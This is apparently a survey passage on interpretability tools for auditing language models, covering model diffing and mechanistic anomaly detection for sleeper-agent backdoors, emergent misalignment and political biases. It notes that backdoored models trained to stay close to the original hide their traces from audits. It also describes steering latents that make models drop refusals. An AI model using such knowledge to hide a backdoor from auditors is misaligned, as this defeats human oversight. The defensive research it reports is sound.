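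Most of the 169 latents on the list had nothing to do with the backdoor. Bricken and colleagues asked Claude to flag any latent whose top examples concerned hatred, deception or deployment, and it flagged 12% of the list, compared with 4% of a random sample. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17%. This model had never learned the backdoor, so the new text alone made latents look suspicious. Most of these latents were active on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the backdoor behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives, which researchers need to rule out by steering.

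The results for the insecure-code model were similar. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents in a smaller model and 8% in the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents in both. In Sonnet, Claude failed to flag the latent that had turned most, so an auditor who relied on automated labels would have discarded the best candidate. Claude saw only short fragments of text, which usually cut off the trigger just before the latent became active.

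In an early comparison, Anthropic's crosscoder also found latents for the sleeper agent but did not separate them from many unrelated ones. The designated shared latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues introduced two months later largely fixed this for the same kind of model, so the advantage of stage-wise diffing may have been short-lived. Stage-wise diffing also requires the fine-tuning data, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies the method to models that have learned to process images and notes that it also assumes training changes individual latents rather than rotating the whole activation space. A general rotation would make every latent appear to have changed.

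### Training on the difference

A more direct solution is to subtract one model's activation from the other's before training the dictionary:

$$\Delta = h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}.$$

An ordinary SAE then learns to reconstruct Δ. In the earlier example, the shared concept has strength 3 in both models, so it cancels out and no longer takes up a latent. The dictionary then represents only what fine-tuning changed, including any changes that don't affect behaviour.

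Dumas and colleagues tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. When they used only latents that latent scaling identified as strongly chat-specific, the difference SAE closed 40–60% of the gap in the models' outputs, compared with 10–20% for a crosscoder. The difference SAE had many more such latents than the crosscoder, which might explain its advantage, so they also trained a version with only 2,304 latents in total. That version still closed 37% of the gap under the stricter definition of chat-specific and 55% under the looser one.

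The difference SAE did this while reconstructing 82% of the variation in its input, compared with 91% for an SAE trained on the chat model. Dumas and colleagues suggest that some of the difference between the models is noise that doesn't affect behaviour, and that the difference SAE left it out. They also describe how to focus on differences that affect behaviour, by finding the tokens where the two models' predictions differ most and then estimating which latents account for those differences. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda developed this method independently.

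Subtraction also discards a concept's original strength. A difference of 1 could mean that an absent concept became weakly present or that a strong concept became slightly stronger. The latent is the same in both cases, so an auditor has to check the original activations to find out which happened.

Kumar compared difference SAEs with crosscoders on a backdoor. The model, SmolLM2-360M, learned from 5,000 code examples to write database queries that are open to attack when the prompt says the year is 2024, and safe ones when it says 2023. Kumar scored each dictionary by its single best latent, using

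$$\text{score} = F_1 \times (1 - \text{false positive rate}),$$

where $F_1$ combines precision (the share of the latent's active inputs that contain the trigger) and recall (the share of trigger inputs on which it is active). The difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01.

A latent in the difference SAE had an $F_1$ score of 0.40, the highest possible in this set-up. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, and 20% of inputs contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore count as active on only a quarter of the trigger inputs, which gives an $F_1$ of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. All the inputs on which the difference SAE's latent counted as active contained the trigger.

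The crosscoder's score is harder to trust. A latent active on a random 5% of inputs would score about 0.08, so a best score of 0.01 among 30,720 latents suggests that these crosscoders had a more basic problem than a weak signal. They also used the L1 penalty, which causes the false exclusive latents described earlier, and Kumar acknowledges that BatchTopK crosscoders might do better. The comparison shows that a difference SAE can represent a backdoor, but it probably exaggerates the gap between the methods.

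It is also weak evidence about unsupervised search, because Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best latent. An auditor without labels would have to pick it out from thousands. The score measures the latent's association with the trigger rather than its effect on the code, so the latent might only detect that the year is 2024.

### Adding the difference to a crosscoder

*Delta-Crosscoder*, from March 2026, keeps the crosscoder's paired directions and adds a term to its loss that rewards it for predicting the difference. It sets aside 20% of the latents as shared and calls the rest $N$. The extra term is

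$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert \left(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}\right) - \sum_{i \in N} f_i \left(d_i^{\text{ft}} - d_i^{\text{base}}\right) \Big\rVert^2.$$

The sum excludes the shared latents, so they can help reconstruct the activations but can't represent the difference between the models. The two groups also have separate limits on how many latents can be active, so common shared concepts can't take all the active slots.

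The choice of training text helps too. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran both models on all the text. The fine-tuned model's answers should contain its new behaviour more often than web pages do, and collecting them doesn't require knowing what the behaviour is. These conversations supplied about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The researchers also included the fine-tuning data by default, but they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

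They tested the method on ten model organisms with one to nine billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, such as that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. Others showed emergent misalignment after training on bad advice, had learned to give clues about a secret word without saying it, or had acquired a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. The last is an example of subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a preference from data that seems unrelated to it.

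For each organism, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder norms, read the text that activated them, and steered with them. Delta-Crosscoder produced a latent that passed both checks for each of the ten organisms. A crosscoder with designated shared latents did so for six, and BatchTopK crosscoders for four or five (the paper lists five successes for one version but reports a total of four). Usually only the top-ranked latent mattered, so an auditor would have had very little to read.

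In the misaligned models, separate latents controlled harmful advice and refusal. Steering with the refusal latent in one direction made a model refuse harmless requests, and steering in the opposite direction made it comply with harmful ones. Many of the latents also affected the original model. For example, the original model rejected the claim about the 450°F oven, but accepted it when steered with the cake latent. Fine-tuning may therefore have made an existing direction more active rather than creating a new one. The cat latent was less convincing because it had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts and made the original model talk about animals in general.

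The researchers knew what each organism had learned when they judged these latents, so ten out of ten measures whether the right latent was near the top of the list, not whether an auditor without that knowledge would have recognised it. Their claim of a 0% false positive rate is also misleading, because they use "false positive" to mean a method's failure to find a latent, which is a miss. A real false positive would be a convincing latent for a change that had not happened.

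The one test for this compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every non-shared latent had a relative decoder norm between 0.492 and 0.506, so none appeared exclusive to either copy. But identical models produce identical activations, so the difference to be predicted is zero on every token. Comparing a model with a version fine-tuned on harmless data would be a harder test, because the activations would differ even though no behaviour worth reporting had changed.

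### Reading the average difference directly

All these methods train a dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues tried doing without one in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated texts, mostly web pages, and averages the difference at the middle layer for each of the first five token positions:

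$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \sum_{x} \left( h_j^{\text{ft}}(x) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x) \right), \qquad j = 1, \dots, 5.$$

The result is five vectors, which the researchers interpret in three ways.

A language model's last step turns its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step to a vector from a middle layer, here $\bar{\delta}_j$, to get a ranked list of tokens. The method assumes that the middle layer stores a concept along roughly the same direction as the last layer does, which isn't always true.

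Patchscope uses the model's remaining layers to translate $\bar{\delta}_j$ into tokens. The researchers write a prompt that repeats a few arbitrary words, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. They replace the middle-layer activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of $\bar{\delta}_j$. The repetition pattern leads the model to produce a word for whatever that activation represents. They repeat this with three sets of words to remove tokens that come from the prompt. A language model chooses the scale that gives the most coherent list of tokens.

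Finally, they steer the fine-tuned model with $\bar{\delta}_j$ on 20 ordinary prompts, using the greatest strength at which the text remains coherent.

The traces were clear. For a model trained on false baking facts, Patchscope produced "Culinary" and "masterful" from text that had nothing to do with cooking. For the cat-loving model, which was trained only on numbers, it produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered, the same model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with "a cozy cat coffee". At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant across the model organisms.

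To test whether these clues were enough to identify an unknown change, the researchers gave them to an investigator agent based on GPT-5. The agent received no hint about the subject of the fine-tuning and could send a limited number of prompts to both models. A second language model, which was given the answer, graded the agent's conclusion from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had identified the broad subject, and higher grades required details such as the specific false facts. The test covered 33 organisms, 20 of them trained on false facts.

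| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or better | Grade 4 or better |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With the activation clues | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the activation clues | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent did better with the clues and no prompts than with 50 prompts and no clues. The gap was even larger for a weaker agent, which reached grade 2 for 97% of organisms with the clues and 12% without them. Chatting worked well only for the secret-word models, whose replies readily revealed that they were playing a guessing game. These results are good evidence of discovery, because the agent had to name the change on its own. But identifying the broad subject is much easier than describing the behaviour, and even with the clues, the agent reached grade 4 for fewer than a third of the organisms.

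### Why the traces are so clear

Averaging the activation differences over many texts works when fine-tuning has shifted the activations in the same direction on every text. Suppose the difference on each text is a constant shift of length 0.1 plus a text-specific change of length 1 in a random direction. The shift is almost invisible on any single text. Averaging over 10,000 texts reduces the random part by a factor of √10,000 = 100, to about 0.01, which is a tenth of the constant shift.

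The researchers suspect that this constant shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by always representing something about cakes, whatever it is reading. To test this, they removed the shift by giving the fine-tuned model the original model's position along $\bar{\delta}$:

$$\tilde{h}^{\text{ft}} = h^{\text{ft}} - \frac{\bar{\delta} \cdot \left(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}\right)}{\lVert \bar{\delta} \rVert^2}\, \bar{\delta}.$$

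If the shift is overfitting, removing it should make predictions worse on the fine-tuning data and better on other text. Removing it did make predictions worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested. On ordinary text, predictions improved in the Qwen and Llama models but got slightly worse in Gemma 3 1B. The researchers attribute this to how far Gemma's activations had moved during fine-tuning, since replacing them along other directions was about as disruptive. So the evidence for overfitting is good for two models and unclear for the third.

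More varied training data should weaken this kind of overfitting. The researchers mixed up to 80,000 ordinary web texts into the 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents reduced the traces significantly. With equal amounts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Qwen and Gemma still mostly learned the false facts, but Llama learned them less well, which partly explains why its traces disappeared at the one-to-ten ratio.

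The results for emergent misalignment are more worrying for an auditor, because mixing ordinary conversations into the bad-advice training data weakened the traces but left the models misaligned, with only a slight reduction for some types of advice. The strength of a trace is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the behaviour, although the agent still did better with the clues than without them.

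The researchers then looked at less artificial training. They compared the base and chat versions of three Qwen and Llama models and found no clear trace of chat-tuning. The one apparent exception was seven Chinese tokens at a single position in Qwen, with meanings such as "under the circumstances", but these may have been unrelated to chat. The researchers did not have the companies' training data, so they judged relevance against a public dataset of conversations. They also tested three models adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images. These showed only faint traces, although the agent could sometimes identify the subject from them.

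The researchers conclude that clear traces are specific to narrow fine-tuning, and warn that model organisms made this way may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training. The 91% success rate therefore applies to unusually easy cases. They recommend mixing as much unrelated data into the fine-tuning data as possible without losing the intended behaviour.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that adding chat data only partly removes the traces of narrow fine-tuning, and that it made the activations look less natural in one group of models trained on false baking facts. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the training recipe also affects how easily tools can interpret the resulting model.

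### What does a dictionary add?

A learned dictionary has not clearly improved on the average activation difference for models with one narrow fine-tuned change. *Delta-Crosscoder* had a language model infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from a latent's five strongest examples and two steered answers. The crosscoder's grades were similar to the best reported for the Activation Difference Lens on false facts and emergent misalignment, equal on the secret-word game, and lower on the cat-loving model. The lens had the advantage of an agent that could question the models, but the crosscoder's examples could have come from the fine-tuning data, which would have made the purpose easy to guess. The crosscoder needed about 200 million tokens of training, while the average uses only 50,000 token positions.

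A dictionary should be more useful when fine-tuning has changed several things, because an average combines them into one vector. Delta-Crosscoder separated harmful advice from refusal, and *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result from comparing the models' scores for the next token instead of their activations. The model had been trained on false facts about both cake baking and comments in computer code. A factorisation method, which like an SAE describes data as a sum of a few patterns, mostly separated the two subjects. It also returned a group of tokens in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. These tokens are a real trace of the fine-tuning, but they are of little use for predicting how the model will behave.

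A dictionary probably helps most when the training was broad. Dumas and colleagues' difference SAE accounted for most of the effect of chat-tuning on Gemma's outputs, while the average showed almost nothing in Qwen and Llama, though the different models prevent a direct comparison. A plausible explanation is that chat-tuning teaches a model to respond differently to different requests, and these changes can cancel out or become negligible in an average. Much of the change also occurs at the template tokens around a user's message, which the first five tokens of a web page don't include.

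The same problem affects backdoors. Suppose fine-tuning adds a constant shift $c$ to every activation and a further change $v$ when a trigger is present. If a fraction $p$ of the texts contain the trigger, the average difference is

$$\bar{\delta} = c + p\,v.$$

On unrelated text, $p$ is close to zero, so the average can reveal a backdoor only if training has also left a constant shift. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin confirmed this in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) by training backdoored models to stay close to the original model on inputs without the trigger. Words related to the hidden behaviour then ranked much lower in the Activation Difference Lens's lists.

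A dictionary can represent $v$ separately from $c$ only if its training text includes the trigger. Bricken et al. and Kumar both supplied such text. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't deliberately include it, and the conversations used for Delta-Crosscoder would be unlikely to contain a rare trigger by chance.

Whichever method produces the candidates, researchers still have to check that they are specific to the model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activation differences in sentences, and tests this on models that each have a different target word. For one base model, the word "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of fine-tuned models that had nothing to do with books. Petrowitsch and colleagues address this problem with control models trained on the same prompts as the backdoored ones, including the triggers, but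 with normal answers. Two results that had looked like successful detections were not, because the controls showed the same signs.

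## Can two models with different architectures be compared?

The comparisons so far have been between a model and a fine-tuned version of it. But a newly released model is often a different network, and an auditor may want to compare it with an older one from another company. In February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken published the first attempt to use a crosscoder for this kind of comparison.

Two unrelated models may split the same text into different tokens. One may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9", so their activations have no obvious pairing. Jiralerspong and Bricken go through both token sequences together and compare the text of the current tokens. If the texts differ, they extend the shorter one by a token and compare again, until both cover the same characters. They then keep only each model's last activation for that stretch, because by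 then the model has processed all of it. The procedure aligned more than 99% of 1,000 test texts for both pairs of models in the study. Most of the failures were chat transcripts, often with unusual characters such as curly quotation marks or emoji.

The activations are not directly comparable either. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B computes 2,880 numbers per token at each layer, while the model it was compared with computes 4,096. Even if two models compute the same number of values, the tenth value in one has no particular relation to the tenth in the other, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's would be meaningless. A crosscoder doesn't need to subtract them, because the two models share only the latent strengths.

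That leaves the crosscoder's preference for shared latents, which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had already found in related models. Write $e^A$ and $e^B$ for the parts of the two activations that a standard crosscoder has not yet rebuilt. The effect of a latent's strength $f_i$ on the total squared error is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i} = -2\left(e^A \cdot d_i^A + e^B \cdot d_i^B\right).$$

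A latent that helps with both errors receives two contributions, and one that helps with a single model receives only one.

### Reserving latents for each model

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary before training begins. Some latents belong to model A ($I_A$), some to model B ($I_B$), and the rest are shared ($I_S$). In their main experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of 131,072 latents for each model, or about 6,550 each. The loss is

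$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\lVert h^A - \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^A \Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert h^B - \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^B \Big\rVert^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where the last term revives latents that have stopped activating. A latent in $I_A$ doesn't appear in the second sum, so its direction in model B is exactly zero and the second contribution to its gradient disappears.

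In the earlier example, a shared latent that reduced the error by 0.6 in each model beat an exclusive one that reduced it by 1.0 in a single model. If the only free latent is reserved for that model, the other model's error no longer counts, and the exclusive concept is the better choice because it reduces the error by 1.0 instead of 0.6.

But the partition doesn't stop a shared concept from taking a reserved latent. If a shared concept would reduce A's error by 1.5 and no shared latent has captured it yet, it would take the reserved latent too. The number of reserved latents is also fixed in advance, so training will push all 6,550 to represent something even if the models differ in only 50 ways. And relative decoder norm is no longer evidence that a concept is exclusive to one model, because every reserved latent is exclusive by construction, so researchers have to check exclusivity in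 some other way.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the method on artificial data with known answers. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Of these concepts, 51 were exclusive to model A and 51 to model B. To imitate a different architecture, they applied a random affine transformation (a linear map plus a constant shift) to all of model B's concepts. They counted a concept as found if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of some latent.

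The DFC found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter for the DFC. However, the DFC usually produced more false positives, which were either reserved latents that had learned a shared concept or latents that matched no concept.

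Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for a safety audit, because a researcher can test and discard a false alarm but can't investigate a latent that never appeared. That is reasonable if there are few enough false alarms to test. The artificial data also favoured the method, because a single affine map exactly relates the two models' shared concepts, which is unlikely to be true of real models.

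Later work with real models suggests that the partition concentrates a difference in the reserved latents but doesn't capture all of it there. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared a small Qwen model with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call software tools. Strengthening one reserved latent raised the share of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. A standard crosscoder gave a 70-point gain with 33 latents. The contrast is smaller than these figures suggest, because two latents from the standard crosscoder gave a 57.5-point gain and the margins of error overlap. Steering with 38 of the DFC's shared latents also gave a 62.5-point gain, so an auditor who read only the reserved latents would have missed much of what the model uses to call tools.

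The partition can also cover one model better than the other. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) applies it to two image models, DINO and CLIP, using small groups of directions instead of single latents. The joint dictionary recovered 82% of the groups in a dictionary trained on DINO alone, but only 53% of the groups in one trained on CLIP alone.

### Do the shared latents mean the same thing in both models?

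If the crosscoder has matched the two models badly, its claims about what is exclusive are worthless. To check the matching, Jiralerspong and Bricken translated steering directions from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used directions for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic (flattering) behaviour, which they had found in Llama without a crosscoder. For each direction $v^A$, they picked the ten shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it and averaged the corresponding Qwen directions,

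$$v^B = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the cosine similarity between $v^A$ and $d_i^A$.

The translated directions worked. Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way as Llama, and both models invented Nobel Prize winners when steered towards hallucination. No single latent had a similarity above 0.38 with any of the three directions, so the crosscoder hadn't simply learned each direction as a latent. The published evidence is a few example answers, but a badly matched dictionary would be unlikely to produce such similar behaviour.

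This test says nothing about the reserved latents, for which Jiralerspong and Bricken developed an exclusivity score. The score measures whether a latent's effect carries over to the other model by a route that doesn't involve the crosscoder:

1. They train an affine map from model A's activations to model B's, by minimising the squared error on paired activations, together with a map in the opposite direction.
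2. They use the map to translate a latent's direction from A to B.
3. They steer A with the original direction and B with the translated one, at ten strengths, while asking open questions such as "What's on your mind?"
4. Claude Opus 4.1 rates how similar the two models' changes in behaviour are, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical). The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating.

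A latent that steers both models towards the same subject therefore scores 1, and one whose effect doesn't carry over at all scores 5. The researchers scored samples of latents from both kinds of crosscoder, leaving out those that were inactive, were hard to interpret or had no clear steering effect. The DFC's reserved latents were concentrated at 5, while many more of the standard crosscoder's most exclusive-looking latents scored 1. The two crosscoders' shared latents had almost identical scores, so the difference was specific to the exclusive ones.

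This is fair evidence that the DFC is better than a standard crosscoder at isolating latents that don't transfer, but a score of 5 is weak evidence about any particular latent. One of the paper's examples is a Llama latent for floating islands, which scored 5. Steering made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". But Qwen was surely trained on text about islands. A random sample of other latents with a score of 5 includes ones for hiking trails, severe winter weather and the web framework Django.

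The likeliest explanation is that the translation failed. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* reports that simple linear maps can carry steering directions between models, but a map that minimises average error may still be poor for directions that rarely matter. The paper's formula, $Wd + b$, may also add a problem of its own. A direction is the difference between two points, so the constant shift should cancel:

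$$\left(W(x+d) + b\right) - (Wx + b) = Wd.$$

Including $b$ pushes every translated direction the same way, whatever the latent represents. A large $b$ could make a shared latent look exclusive to one model.

### Llama and Qwen

To compare Llama and Qwen, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a DFC on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from chats. More than 9,000 of the reserved latents were active and interpretable. Based on their top examples, Claude flagged 251 Qwen latents and 351 Llama latents as possibly concerning. The researchers then looked for candidates whose effects they could confirm by steering.

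The clearest result was a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen ordinarily declines to answer when asked about the significance of 4 June 1989, when the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests. It described the protests, the use of troops and the civilian casualties when the researchers suppressed the latent, and said that the government's actions had aimed at social stability and national unity when they strengthened it. Across 30 sensitive questions, Claude's ratings of how far Qwen's answers agreed with the government's positions rose and fell with the steering strength, while the answers stayed coherent. Strengthening the latent made Qwen talk about the Communist Party even when the researchers asked about controversies in other countries, so the latent doesn't represent propaganda in general.

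Its automated label, which mentions human rights issues, dissent and the persecution of activists, again describes the text that activates the latent rather than the latent's effect.

Three narrower Qwen latents concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to developing countries. Strengthening any one of these made Qwen bring up government positions in reply to "What's on your mind?" With the Taiwan latent strengthened, for example, it said, "I am a Chinese AI model, and I represent the Chinese government." Suppressing these latents had no interpretable effect.

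In Llama, the main finding was a latent for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great. When asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, Llama ordinarily suggested Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. When the latent was strengthened slightly, Llama ranked the United States first in the economy, military power, innovation and several other areas. At much higher strengths, Llama answered requests to describe China, India or Italy by describing the United States.

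The evidence is stronger for Qwen's Communist Party latent than for Llama's exceptionalism latent. Suppressing the Communist Party latent removes something Qwen does without any intervention, which links the latent to the model's ordinary behaviour. Llama's ordinary answers were balanced, and suppressing the exceptionalism latent had no notable effect on them. The experiment shows that Llama can be made to boast about America, but not that it tends to do so without intervention.

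Jiralerspong and Bricken also report that steering with either latent had almost no effect in the other model. This result adds little evidence, because a reserved latent has no direction in the other model. Adding a zero vector there would change nothing, and a translated direction could fail for the same reasons as the translated direction for floating islands.

### GPT-OSS and DeepSeek

The second comparison was between GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model to imitate its stronger R1 model. The DFC again found a Communist Party latent, this time on the DeepSeek side, and steering had the same effects as before. This shows that the method can recover the latent with a different partner model, but it is not an independent case because the DeepSeek model is descended from Qwen.

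GPT-OSS had a reserved latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. The model ordinarily refuses requests for song lyrics or passages from novels, citing copyright in its written reasoning. Suppressing the latent made it try to comply, although its answers became much less coherent and most of the "quotations" were invented. Strengthening the latent made it treat a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich as copyrighted. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), the researchers' summary of the work, adds that the DeepSeek model readily attempts such requests. The latent therefore corresponds to a difference between the two models' ordinary answers.

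Another GPT-OSS latent concerned the model's identity. Its label mentions only OpenAI, but strengthening it made the model repeatedly say it was ChatGPT. The model did so reliably only at strengths that had already damaged its coherence. This latent is the least informative of the findings, since an OpenAI model would be expected to associate itself with ChatGPT.

### Which findings were unexpected?

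The researchers expected political latents, and chose to compare Llama with Qwen, because earlier work had found that a larger DeepSeek model refuses questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. Their instructions for flagging latents also told Claude to look for "censorship or information filtering", among other things. The Anthropic summary nevertheless describes the Communist Party latent as the kind of "unknown unknown" that traditional testing can miss. Traditional testing had already found the behaviour in a related model, so it is better to say that the method successfully recovered something known.

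Across the two comparisons, only the copyright latent revealed a behavioural difference that the researchers say they had not known about, which makes it the one good example of discovery. Anyone who asked both models for song lyrics would have noticed the difference, but the search found it without anybody having to think of asking.

Most of the other reserved latents matched no meaningful difference in behaviour. Even among those Claude flagged, the large majority concerned general subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking, and similar latents were often reserved for each model. For instance, Llama and Qwen each had a reserved latent for attempts to bypass a model's safety training, although both refuse such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. The crosscoder may also have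 split a shared concept into two latents, one for each model, as standard crosscoders do.

A control could show how many exclusive latents to expect by chance. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how language changes, describes a "null" crosscoder with the same data, dictionary size and training procedure as the real one. The researchers trust the real crosscoder only if it has at least twice as many condition-specific latents as the null. A DFC has a fixed number of reserved latents, so counting them wouldn't work, but researchers could compare how many pass the later checks.

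### Would another training run find the same latents?

Training a crosscoder from a different random seed can produce a different dictionary, as with ordinary SAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of latents were shared across seeds in an SAE with about 131,000 latents.

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs to compare Llama with Qwen. Three reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and used different seeds. The other two reserved 3% and 1% for each model.

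| Subject of the latent | 5% reserved (three runs) | 3% reserved | 1% reserved | All runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Communist Party alignment | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese lending | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 5 |

The paper gives two figures for how often American exceptionalism appeared, "2/3 runs" and "4/5 runs". Both are correct. The first covers only the three runs with a 5% partition, and the second adds the two runs with smaller partitions. The first better shows the effect of the random seed, because only the seed changed between those runs. The smaller partitions missed the Hong Kong and Taiwan latents, which suggests that finer distinctions need more reserved places, but a single run at each size can't separate the effect of size from that of the seed.

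Even deciding whether runs agree takes some judgement. One run's Communist Party latent is labelled as Chinese dissidents and persecution, while another's covers authoritarian governments more generally. With 3% reserved, the latent counted as American exceptionalism is labelled as persuasive political rhetoric.

A standard crosscoder in the same exercise found a broad version of the Communist Party latent but no latent for American exceptionalism. The Communist Party latent ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so an auditor would have missed it by reading only the top 1,310 latents, to match the 1% DFC, but would have reached it by reading as many as the 5% DFC reserves. The DFC still produced more specific latents, though the exercise tried only one standard crosscoder.

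Repeating the training is one remedy. If each run has a two-thirds chance of finding a given latent, three independent runs will find it at least once with probability $1 - (1/3)^3 \approx 96\%$. A latent with a one-third chance would still be missed about 30% of the time. Each run took about a day on one graphics processor, so labelling and testing the extra candidates would probably be more work than the training.

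Latents that vary between runs may also matter less individually. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that stable SAE latents carry most of the information relevant to a model's predictions. The unstable ones often came from a small region of activation space that reappeared in every run but was divided differently each time. If this also holds for crosscoders, comparing such regions across runs would be more reliable than matching individual latents. The GPT-OSS and DeepSeek comparison has no repeated runs, so nobody knows how often the search would find the copyright latent, the only surprising result.

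### An exclusive representation is not an exclusive concept

Qwen's Communist Party latent is a direction for the party's positions that, according to Jiralerspong and Bricken, has no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Llama may still contain information about those positions.

Suppose Qwen represents the Chinese government's official position on Taiwan with one direction, while Llama combines separate directions for Taiwan, the Chinese government and official statements. Llama could still explain the position, and could probably write a convincing speech defending it. But a crosscoder might learn a latent reserved for Qwen, because one latent reconstructs Qwen's activations more efficiently than three. That latent would reflect a difference in how the two models store the information. We can only find out whether they also use it differently by comparing their answers.

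Two models can also share a latent but use it differently. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary on four small models from different families, using an extended version of the same token alignment. It retained 96.6% of the explained variance of four separate SAEs, so a shared set of latents can capture most of what these models represent. A clear label for a latent in one model usually described it well in the others too. But measures of how the latents relate to each model's input and output correlated at only about 0.5 between models. For example, if one model mentions a dangerous chemical to refuse a request and another mentions it to help, both may use the same latent for the chemical. A search of the reserved latents could miss this difference.

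## Can unusual computation be flagged without saying what is unusual?

Unlike model diffing, mechanistic anomaly detection usually needs only one model, together with a trusted set of normal inputs.

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report information it holds internally.) The owners want to know whether the diamond is safe, but they can only check whether it appears on camera. If a robber replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, the model correctly predicts a picture of a diamond, just as it would if the real one were still there.

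Christiano proposes collecting cases in which the diamond appeared on camera because it really was there, and finding an explanation of how the model makes its prediction in those cases. The explanation might be that the model represents a stable object reflecting light into the cameras. After the swap, the model makes the same prediction but this explanation no longer holds, so the detector should flag the case.

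More formally, let $f(x)$ be a number computed from the model's output, such as the predicted probability that the diamond will appear, and let $\mathbb{E}[f]$ be its average on the trusted set. For a new input $x^*$, the aim is to find how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the same reasons that explain the variation on the trusted set. Ordinary outlier detection looks for unusual inputs instead, so it may flag a strange input that the model processes normally and miss an innocuous one that triggers abnormal computation.

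The owners may be confident that bad reasons are rare in the trusted set even if they don't know which reasons are bad. Suppose that in 95% of trusted cases the diamond appears safe because nobody tried to steal it, in 4.9% because a guard stopped a thief, and in 0.1% because somebody tampered with the cameras. The owners know only that bad reasons account for at most 0.2% of cases, so any collection of reasons that covers at least 99.8% could be the complete set of good ones. Such a collection can leave out tampering but not the guard, so the method flags a new case that depends on tampering and accepts one that depends on the guard.

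If guards had stopped thieves in only 0.1% of the trusted cases, the method would flag the guard too. Christiano expects that a detector could flag a creative new defence of the diamond as readily as tampering. He suggests comparing several sensors to tell the two apart, but this also requires explanations, and ARC had not yet adequately defined an explanation.

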